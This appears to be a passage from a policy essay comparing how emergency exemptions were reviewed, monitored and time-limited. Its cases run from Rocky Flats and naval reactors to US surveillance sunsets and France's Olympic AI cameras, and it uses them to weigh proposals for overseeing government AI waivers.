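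Safety checks continued after authorisation. In April 2021 federal agencies recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six reports of a rare type of blood clot among more than 6.8 million doses. No trial of practical size could have reliably detected such a rare effect. Vaccinations resumed ten days later with a warning.

The emergency authorization of COVID-19 vaccines kept a controlled trial, independent reviewers, public scrutiny and a way to detect harm afterwards. It mainly shortened the follow-up period, which the FDA wanted to last at least six months for full approval. An authority using Article 46 of the EU's AI Act could follow this example by demanding test results from real emergencies, or it could repeat the mistake made with COVID-19 antibody tests by relying on the maker's claims.

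### Hazardous waste at a secret air base

US environmental laws also let the president grant exemptions. The main hazardous waste law allows the president to exempt a federal site for a year at a time if this is in the "paramount interest" of the country. In 1980, President Carter exempted Fort Allen, a military site in Puerto Rico, from all of that law and from other environmental laws.

A narrower exemption covers an Air Force site near Groom Lake in Nevada, known as Area 51. Former workers said the open burning of hazardous waste there had poisoned them, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case* (1998). In 1994 they sued the Air Force for allegedly breaking the waste law and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to inspect the site.

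The government defeated the first suit with the state secrets privilege. The Air Force would not confirm that there was hazardous waste at the site, and without evidence of it the workers could not prove their case. The Ninth Circuit upheld this result in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998). The workers argued that Congress had replaced the privilege by giving the president power to exempt sites, but the court held that the government could use either.

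The suit against the EPA achieved more. After the workers filed it, the agency inspected the site, made its report available to Nevada officials with security clearances, and agreed with the Air Force on future compliance. The trial judge then ruled that the law required the EPA to publish its report unless the president granted an exemption. In 1995 President Clinton exempted the site, but only from rules that would disclose classified information, so the Air Force still had to handle its waste lawfully.

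This exemption is well designed on paper because it protects the secret without lifting the safety rule. But it did little for the sick workers, who could not use the inspection report to show what they had breathed. The White House (2003) was still renewing the exemption eight years later. No measured results are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Air Force stopped burning dangerous waste or only kept the evidence classified.

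### Clean Air Act exemptions since 2025

The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a source of toxic air pollution for up to two years if the technology to meet a standard is "not available" and an exemption is in the national security interest. No president had used this power before 2025. That March, the Trump administration invited companies to apply by email, and by the end of the year the president had exempted more than 180 facilities.

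Olalde (2026) obtained 3,000 pages of emails for *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation’s Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules*. The EPA acknowledged that its air quality experts had played no meaningful role in deciding who received an exemption. About 250,000 people live within a mile of the exempt facilities, which are in 38 states and Puerto Rico.

| Industry | Facilities exempted |
|---|---|
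| Coal-fired power plants | 71, about a third of the industry |
| Petrochemical plants | 50, rising to 70 in July 2026 |
| Commercial sterilisation plants | 40, nearly 45% of the industry |
| Taconite iron-ore processing | The entire industry |
| Coke ovens, which make fuel for steelmaking | The entire industry |
| Copper smelters | One of the two in operation |

Many of these figures come from Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026), by a lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that is suing over the exemptions. According to the article, the EPA had expected the suspended rules to cut cancer risk by up to 96% near petrochemical plants and up to 92% near sterilisation plants. These are predicted maximum reductions, not measured harm, and it is too early to know the exemptions' actual effect. Many facilities must still follow older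 limits, because the exemptions cover only updates to the rules. However, some of the suspended updates required regular leak monitoring, so the exemptions also remove data that would help measure their effect.

The administration argues that heavy industry matters to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's New Use of Exemptions to Aid Steel Faces Legal Hurdles*. That is plausible for steel, and hospitals would struggle without sterile equipment. The administration's claim that the technology to meet emissions standards is unavailable is weaker. In October 2025 the EPA concluded that coke ovens would not face significant immediate difficulty in meeting their standards. Six weeks later, the president determined that the technology to meet them was not available. NRDC's lawyers also say that some exempt power plants and sterilisers had already reported emissions low enough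 to comply.

NRDC and other groups have brought five lawsuits. One challenges the first 68 coal plant exemptions on the ground that the law requires a separate finding for each facility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*. The Justice Department says courts may not review the president's determinations. If judges agree, the law's two conditions will do little to limit a president who is willing to state that they are met. No ruling on this question had appeared by early December 2026.

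The exemptions are temporary, but the limits may never return in their original form because the EPA is reconsidering several of the rules. A company that expects a weaker rule in two years has little reason to buy the equipment now.

### Rocky Flats and the board that followed

From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission ran the US nuclear weapons plants and set its own safety rules for them, as did its successors, including the Department of Energy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a separate agency that has regulated private nuclear power stations since 1975, had no general authority over the weapons plants. Offenhauer (2009), in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a history written for that board, explains that Cold War urgency served to justify both secrecy and putting production ahead of safety.

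Rocky Flats, a plant 16 miles from Denver, made the plutonium cores of most US nuclear warheads. A fire in 1957 spread contamination beyond the site, but the public did not learn of it until 1970, according to Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship's *Rocky Flats History* (2014). By then, a second major fire had broken out, and independent scientists had found plutonium outside the plant. The plant's contractors had limited reason to worry about the costs of fires and contamination because the government protected them from most financial risks, according to Buffer's *Beyond the Buildings at the place called "Rocky Flats"* (2003).

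In June 1989, federal agents raided the Rocky Flats plant over suspected environmental crimes. Production stopped that December and never resumed. The contractor, Rockwell, admitted breaking the Clean Water Act and was fined $18.5 million, News From The States reported. The cleanup finished in 2005 and cost $7 billion, almost 400 times the fine. According to the Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats Site, Colorado*, about 1,300 acres remain unfit for unrestricted use, and the department still has to treat contaminated groundwater there.

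The effect on health is less certain. Some independent studies raised concerns about cancer in nearby neighbourhoods, but a later study by the state health department found no overall excess. Decades of secrecy made the question harder to answer, because people who did not know about the 1957 fire had no reason to record where they were at the time.

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, after the Chernobyl disaster and revelations about the ageing weapons plants. Some policymakers feared that a regulator with full powers would delay weapons production enough to amount to "unilateral disarmament". As a compromise, Congress gave the board's five experts the power to investigate, issue subpoenas and make recommendations. The energy secretary may reject a recommendation but must respond to it within a fixed time.

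According to Offenhauer, energy secretaries accepted all of the board's formal recommendations in its first 20 years. This suggests that an adviser can have influence, although the board may have avoided recommendations it expected a secretary to reject. The department later rejected a 2019 recommendation on protecting workers at a South Carolina site that handles tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads.

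The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is now much weaker. It has had only one member and no quorum since October 2025 (Nuclear News, *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*, 2025). In July 2026 the board told Congress that the department had explicitly denied eight of its requests for access in six months (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). One request was for the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads. Officials said these documents were for internal use only. The board also could not review the electrical testers that Pantex relies on to keep stray current away from nuclear explosives.

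The department said it refused some other requests because the meetings or documents largely concerned matters outside the board's remit. But the board had received some of this information for years, and it lost access just as weapons production was increasing. In late November, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada nuclear site.

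### The exempt programme that stayed safe

The Department of Energy and the Navy jointly run another secretive nuclear programme, Naval Reactors, which designs and oversees the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. The NRC does not license these reactors, and the safety board has no authority over them. Yet the programme's record is very different from that of Rocky Flats. The programme operates 97 reactors and has accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation, according to the Department of Energy (2025).

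The best outside evidence is old but detailed. Congress asked GAO, its audit office, to investigate allegations of unsafe reactors and radiation exposure at the programme's laboratories and land-based training reactors. GAO (1991) reviewed more than 1,700 incident reports and found no accident that had damaged reactor fuel. It also found no evidence, in records going back to 1967, that any worker had exceeded the federal radiation limit of 5 rem a year. Studies at Yale and Johns Hopkins, which the programme describes in *Protection of People*, found no cancer risk linked to radiation among about 76,000 submariners and 70,000 shipyard workers.

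One likely reason for this record is that staff reported and corrected small faults. GAO counted 919 formal safety audits by the programme's field offices in three years. At the Idaho site, inspectors recorded 199 mostly minor radiological faults in one month and marked all as corrected. One classified incident report described an employee's mild shock from a vending machine.

The programme also sought outside criticism that the law did not require. It regularly asked the NRC to review its designs. When the NRC worried that an accident at one training reactor could release too much radiation, the programme ordered changes. Staff at one laboratory checked 360 NRC notices about parts and problems in civilian reactors and found 30 that applied to their own.

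Naval Reactors had stronger incentives to keep its reactors safe than the contractors at Rocky Flats had to keep their plant safe. Submarine crews live close to the reactors they operate, so they would be among the first victims of a serious accident. Nuclear ships also visited ports in more than 50 countries and US dependencies, which accepted them on the assurance that they were safe. The Navy could have lost much of that access after a single large release of radioactive material. The programme's director serves for eight years and is responsible for reactors from design to disposal, and so is more likely to face the consequences of a bad decision.

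The engineering may also have been easier. The seven training reactors GAO examined had less combined power than one typical commercial reactor, and their builders had designed them to withstand combat.

The programme's record has flaws. GAO found that its laboratories had buried chemical waste for years, and that groundwater at one of them contained more of a solvent than drinking water standards allow. A reactor can also contribute to a disaster without releasing radiation. The submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably after a leak caused its reactor to shut down, leaving the submarine without enough power to surface.

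### What separated the better cases from the worse

| Case | Secrecy | Review before use | Feedback after use | Who faced the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody tests | Low | The manufacturers alone | Government testing within weeks | People who trusted a wrong result |
| Hydroxychloroquine | Low | The FDA, on thin evidence | Trials run by others | Hospital patients |
| Covid vaccines | Low | The FDA and outside experts | Continuous reports of side effects | People who received them |
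| Groom Lake | Very high | None from outside until the workers sued | Classified | Workers |
| Clean Air Act exemptions | Low, but with few reasons given | The president, without the EPA's experts | Less leak monitoring | Neighbours |
| Rocky Flats | High | The government agency that ran the plant | Decades late | Workers, neighbours and taxpayers |
| Naval reactors | High | The programme, with advice from the NRC | Constant incident reports | Crews first |

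Secrecy had more effect on how long failures lasted than on whether they happened. Rocky Flats and the naval reactors were both highly secret but had different results, and the antibody tests failed in public view. The FDA corrected its antibody policy in seven weeks because doctors and scientists could see that the tests were bad, whereas people near Rocky Flats waited 13 years to hear about the first fire.

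Independent review before use helped, sometimes even when it was not compulsory. Naval Reactors invited it, and the FDA held vaccines to a higher standard than the law required. Both choices depended on the people in charge, so they offer weak protection if a less careful successor takes over.

The cases differ most clearly in the feedback collected after use. The FDA could withdraw hydroxychloroquine because someone was counting deaths, and Naval Reactors could fix a faulty component because someone had reported it. The Clean Air Act exemptions are worrying partly because they also suspend some of the measurements.

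It also mattered who would suffer from a mistake. Like a submarine crew, a ship's crew that relies on an automatic gun to shoot down missiles has every reason to complain if the gun is unreliable. An intelligence agency whose model wrongly flags a traveller is closer to the managers of Rocky Flats, because most of the harm falls on someone who has no influence over the agency and may never learn the cause.

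The cases only partly support the ratchet effect. Review of antibody tests soon resumed in a stronger form, and the main vaccines later received full approval. At Groom Lake, a one-year exemption became routine. The weapons plants gained an outside watchdog after four decades without one, but the government has since let it shrink to a single member.

Seven American cases cannot prove which factor matters most, and several of the factors occur together. For example, a secret programme is usually harder to review. Many of the failures became known only through a raid, a lawsuit or a scandal, so the table would omit any classified programme whose success or failure stayed secret. Much of the evidence on the naval reactors comes from the programme itself, and GAO's audit covered only sites on land.

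A fairer study would include every waiver of one kind, even the unremarkable ones. Fierce Biotech reported that the FDA had authorised an average of nearly one Covid test a day since the beginning of the pandemic. Researchers could measure how much review improved accuracy by comparing those tests with tests sold without review.

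## Whether time limits, reporting and outside review work

The Groom Lake exemption lasted only a year at a time, but presidents kept renewing it. Lawmakers still rely heavily on time limits to keep exceptional powers narrow. They usually use a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Congress attached sunset clauses to two surveillance powers that have since expired, so American surveillance law provides a long record of how these clauses work.

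### Phone records under section 215

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI ask the surveillance court for business records and other items for terrorism investigations. It was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress renewed it in 2006, 2010 and 2011.

From May 2006 the court also let the NSA use section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. Few members of Congress knew about this when they voted. In 2011 the government prepared a classified briefing paper for them, but the House intelligence committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House. The sunset clause forced Congress to vote, but most members did not have the information they needed to vote sensibly.

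In June 2013, Edward Snowden leaked a court order for phone records. Officials credited NSA surveillance with helping to disrupt dozens of terrorist plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checked that claim against classified files and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the phone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The best example of the records helping was the case of a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without them. The board also concluded, by three votes to two, that section 215 did not authorise bulk collection. It has lacked a quorum since January 2025.

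Six months later the same board found that section 702, the power to intercept foreigners' messages, was valuable and largely lawful. The board evidently did not oppose all surveillance, which makes its verdict on phone records more persuasive.

When section 215 next came up for renewal, on 1 June 2015, Congress knew how it was being used. Congress let the power lapse for a day and then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the phone companies and made the NSA seek court approval for specific searches. An appeals court had added to the pressure for reform by ruling in May that the old programme was unlawful, but the deadline also mattered because supporters of the programme needed Congress to pass a law to keep it.

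The narrower programme did badly too. In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of call records because phone companies had sent it data it had no right to receive, and in early 2019 it stopped collecting them. The programme had cost about $100 million and, according to a 2020 report by the board, had given the FBI new information only twice. The administration had nonetheless asked Congress to make the power permanent. Section 215 expired on 15 March 2020 when Congress failed to agree on a renewal, though the FBI could still use it in investigations that had begun earlier.

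By then the phone-records programme had already ended, so the sunset clause did not end it. The clause had its main effect in 2015, when it gave Congress a reason to act on what the leak, the board and the court had revealed.

### Section 702 after its expiry date

Congress passed section 702 in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026), which found that supporters and critics disagreed about what the resulting numbers showed. An amendment requiring a warrant to search for Americans' messages had failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

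The FBI reported about 57,000 searches for Americans in 2023 and about 5,500 in 2024. The drop suggests that reporting and reform worked, but the totals may miss some searches, because the government reportedly kept no audit trail for the ones the surveillance court criticised in March 2026.

Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) described section 702's 2026 deadline as a chance for Congress to play an active part in oversight. Congress instead extended the law by ten days, and then by another 45. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the House passed the second extension by 261 votes to 111, a day after approving a three-year renewal that the Senate declined to take up. According to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026), talks then collapsed over President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official,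 to lead the intelligence agencies. Section 702 lapsed for the first time on 12 June.

Surveillance under section 702 continued after the section expired. *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, explains that under the transition rules, court orders issued before the lapse stay in effect until they expire. The surveillance court's March order therefore lets agencies keep collecting until 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse. Phone and internet companies must still comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. In 2008, the court held that it could still enforce directives issued under an expired surveillance law.

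There are good reasons for such a rule. McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that the programme collects the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year, and that the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. If those figures are even roughly right, stopping the programme overnight because of a dispute about one appointment would have been reckless. But the rule also reduces the pressure a deadline is supposed to create. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told NPR that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk Congress could avoid (Michigan Public (2026)).

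If Congress does nothing before March, the government will generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In June, however, the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have officials identify other ways of collecting the intelligence and, "if necessary", draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. A court might reject such an order. If the order survived, the sunset clause would have replaced a power that Congress wrote and a court reviewed each year with one that rested on the president's own authority.

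The lapse of section 702 has not yet stopped any surveillance, and Congress may restore the law before it does. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported in late November that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted a renewal before the newly elected Congress takes over in January. They hoped to attach it to the yearly defence bill, according to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Opponents would then have to get the clause removed or vote against the whole bill. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, told Sledge he had never felt so close to real reform. If he is right, the lapse has given reformers more influence than any of the earlier renewals did.

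### France's experimental Olympic cameras

In May 2023, France passed a law that allowed AI software, for a limited time, to analyse live footage from security cameras at large sporting and cultural events, in preparation for the 2024 Paris Olympics. The permission came from national law and was not an exemption from the EU's AI Act. Companies and towns had already been using such software, but its legality was uncertain.

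The safeguards were extensive. The software could alert operators to only eight kinds of event, such as an abandoned bag, a fire or a dangerously dense crowd, and could not use face recognition or other biometrics. A prefect had to authorise each deployment, for a renewable one-month period. The data protection regulator inspected the systems, and an independent committee evaluated them. The experiment was to end on 31 March 2025.

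The results were mixed. The French Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025) counted 47 deployments using about 800 cameras and costing about €0.9 million in total. The software was fairly good at detecting overcrowding and people in forbidden areas, but very poor at detecting fires and people who had fallen. Its alerts led to one intervention by the Paris police and seven by the national railway's security staff. These figures may understate the software's usefulness at an ordinary station, because it had less to add during the Games, when so many police and security staff were present.

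The official Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) called the system's operational value "limited but real" and left politicians to decide whether to continue. The committee had difficulty measuring how many events the software missed, which is a serious gap for a system meant to find dangers. The senators thought the evidence too thin to justify keeping the software permanently or abandoning it, and recommended another trial.

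Parliament tried to extend the experiment through a law on transport security. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had not even an indirect link to the original bill, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a submission in a later case. The experiment therefore had no legal basis for almost a year. In March 2026 a law on the 2030 Winter Olympics revived it until the end of 2027, more than two years before those Games begin.

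The government soon proposed an extension to 2030, but in June 2026 an Assembly committee adopted an amendment deleting it. K/Bidi and Faucillon (2026), in *Amendement N°CL513*, pointed out that the software had mistaken street furniture and homeless people for abandoned luggage. The government moved to restore the clause, and the final law, known as RIPOST, contains it. The Constitutional Council upheld most of that law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026).

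RIPOST also widens the experiment beyond events. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that police may now use the software around buildings and public places that are permanently at risk. Each authorisation can last up to three months, and officials can renew it for as long as the threat persists. The group expects near-permanent surveillance and asks whether the evaluation committee, which had doubted the software's usefulness, will continue.

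The extensions may have been made in good faith, since a short trial at heavily policed events produced little data and a longer one in ordinary stations could produce more. But Parliament had not decided in advance what result would count as failure, so a disappointing trial could lead to another trial as easily as a successful one could. Parliament could still set a threshold, for instance by requiring fire detection to end unless the software finds a fixed share of staged fires.

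### Emergencies that Congress cannot easily end

A legislature can also keep the right to end a power whenever it chooses. In 1973 a US Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest dating from 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under it, the president must declare an emergency formally, name the laws whose powers it activates and renew it each year, or it lapses. Every six months, each house of Congress must meet to consider whether to end the emergency. The Act originally let the two houses end an emergency by simple majority, without the president's signature.

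The Supreme Court removed that option in 1983, when it held in INS v Chadha that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. The case concerned a foreign student whom the House had voted to deport after immigration officials decided he could stay. Congress amended the emergencies law in 1985 to comply. Since then, ending an emergency against the president's wishes has in practice required a two-thirds vote in both houses, because the president can veto the resolution.

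This difference decided the dispute over the emergency President Trump declared at the Mexican border in 2019. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Those votes would have ended the emergency under the original Act, but Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Congress has had more success when the president did not resist. In April 2023 President Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid emergency, which he had already planned to end a month later.

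About 50 US national emergencies were in force by late 2025, and roughly half had lasted more than ten years. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979 in response to the hostage crisis in Iran. Most of these emergencies support economic sanctions, so emergency powers affect much less of American life than the number suggests. These long-running emergencies are still strong evidence that yearly renewal becomes a formality when the official who benefits from a power also renews it. Congress also ignored its duty to consider each emergency every six months for about four decades.

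In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed making an emergency harder to renew each time. The executive could act alone for about a week, after which a simple majority of the legislature could approve the emergency for two months. Another two months would need 60% of the vote, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%, so an emergency would continue only while most of the opposition agreed that it was necessary.

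An 80% rule would have ended the section 702 programme long ago, although section 702 is a surveillance law rather than an emergency power. The House's second short extension in April 2026 won about 70% of the votes cast, and the Senate's renewal in 2024 won 64%. The rule would have less effect just after an attack. The French Assembly extended the state of emergency in July 2016, days after the lorry attack in Nice, with 95% of votes in favour, excluding abstentions.

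South Africa's 1996 constitution has a milder version of Ackerman's idea, in which the first extension of a state of emergency needs a majority and later ones need 60%. The country has never tested it. During the pandemic, the government instead relied for about two years on a disaster law that let a minister extend the special measures a month at a time. A strict procedure may therefore lead a government to use a looser one. Ackerman's idea still has very little practical evidence behind it.

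### Britain's Independent Reviewer

Congress voted on section 215 in ignorance for years because almost nobody outside the agencies could examine the programme and report in public. The UK gives that job to its Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, usually a senior barrister with a security clearance. The Reviewer can read secret documents and question police and intelligence officers, but cannot order changes. Ministers must put the Reviewer's reports before Parliament.

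Governments have followed some important advice from outside reviewers. In 2015 David Anderson, then Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, recommended replacing the country's scattered interception laws and having judges authorise warrants. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gave judges a veto, although ministers still decide first. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that the old law violated privacy rights, partly because ministers could authorise bulk interception without independent approval, a fault Anderson had already identified.

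While Parliament was debating that Act, Anderson also reviewed the agencies' bulk powers with a small security-cleared team that included a technical expert. They examined about 60 examples of the powers in use and found the case for three of the four powers proven. The case for the fourth, large-scale hacking, was not yet proven, but they thought the power was worth allowing in principle. Their only recommendation was a panel of experts to advise on changing technology, and Parliament created one. The review is probably the closest precedent for having security-cleared people evaluate an intelligence agency's AI, though the team studied whether the powers were useful and did not measure software error rates.

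Governments have also rejected the Reviewer's advice, especially when it would have limited their discretion. Anderson wanted bans on terrorist organisations to expire unless ministers renewed them. The government refused, so a group must normally apply to have its ban lifted. Anderson also recommended that police should need some suspicion before detaining travellers for questioning at ports, but ministers kept the power to detain them without suspicion.

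Police in Great Britain used section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000 to stop and search more than 250,000 people in 2008–09 without needing to suspect them of anything. Lord Carlile, Anderson's predecessor as Reviewer, complained repeatedly that the power was used poorly and unnecessarily, but the government suspended it only in July 2010, after the European Court of Human Rights had ruled against it.

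### Which proposals for AI have evidence behind them

The civil society groups that opposed the AI Act's national security exclusion wanted governments to show that each exemption was necessary and proportionate. Other reformers want to narrow exemptions through public counts of waivers, review by outside evaluators with security clearances, or fixed expiry dates. The evidence is stronger for some of these proposals than for others.

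| Proposal | Closest record | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| A necessity test for each use | The Dutch TIB can refuse an operation; US presidents have judged their own Clean Air Act exemptions | Fair if an outsider decides, poor if the user does |
| Public counts of waivers | Yearly figures on section 702 | Good that agencies can publish totals, weak that totals alone change behaviour |
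| Cleared independent evaluators | The US privacy board in 2014 and Anderson's review of bulk powers | The best of the five, though neither tested an AI model |
| Fixed expiry | Sections 215 and 702, and France's cameras | Good that it forces a decision, weak that it ends the power |
| A larger majority for each renewal | South Africa's unused constitutional rule | Almost none |

Officials object that a necessity test would be too slow. For individual wiretaps, American surveillance law lets the attorney general approve one immediately in an emergency but requires an application to the court within seven days. The Pentagon could copy this for autonomous weapons, whose waivers currently have no binding end date. In an urgent case, the Deputy Secretary could let the Army use its launcher-hunting drone for 30 days, after which the Army would have to ground it unless the ordinary reviewers had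 approved it. This would answer the objection about speed, but it wouldn't fully replace review before use because the drone could still hit the wrong lorry on the first day.

US intelligence agencies have publicly reported the number of section 702 targets each year since 2014, even though the surveillance itself is secret. The number rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to more than 290,000 in 2024. Very small numbers are harder to publish safely. If the Pentagon announced one autonomous weapons waiver during a war, an enemy would learn that a new kind of weapon was probably in service. The Pentagon could delay publishing that figure by a year or two, while still telling the defence committees at once.

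Cleared evaluators work under the same secrecy rules as the officials they check, so secrecy is a weak reason to reject them. Their independence is a bigger worry, because a reviewer who needs an agency's cooperation may soften a report to keep it, and a president can dismiss board members who refuse to soften theirs. Anderson's team also depended on the agencies for its examples. Evaluators of an AI model should therefore choose their own test cases, including messages the model did not flag, since an agency could easily pick only cases where the model worked.

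The strongest objection to expiry dates is that legislatures renew powers routinely, and the record largely supports it. Congress had better information in 2015 than in 2011 because an outside body had reported before the vote, so it might help if the law required a fresh evaluation before each renewal. A ban on unrelated clauses in bills might also help. France's ban delayed the camera extension by a year, while American leaders can still attach a surveillance power to a defence bill. Lawmakers should also decide in advance what stops on the expiry date, which for section 702 was almost nothing.

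Fixed expiry dates also work poorly for software, because engineers might replace most of a model a month after an official grants a two-year waiver. A waiver could instead end when the model changes substantially, just as the Pentagon's directive can require new reviews of a weapon when its algorithms change. But an agency might then call every change minor to keep its waiver.
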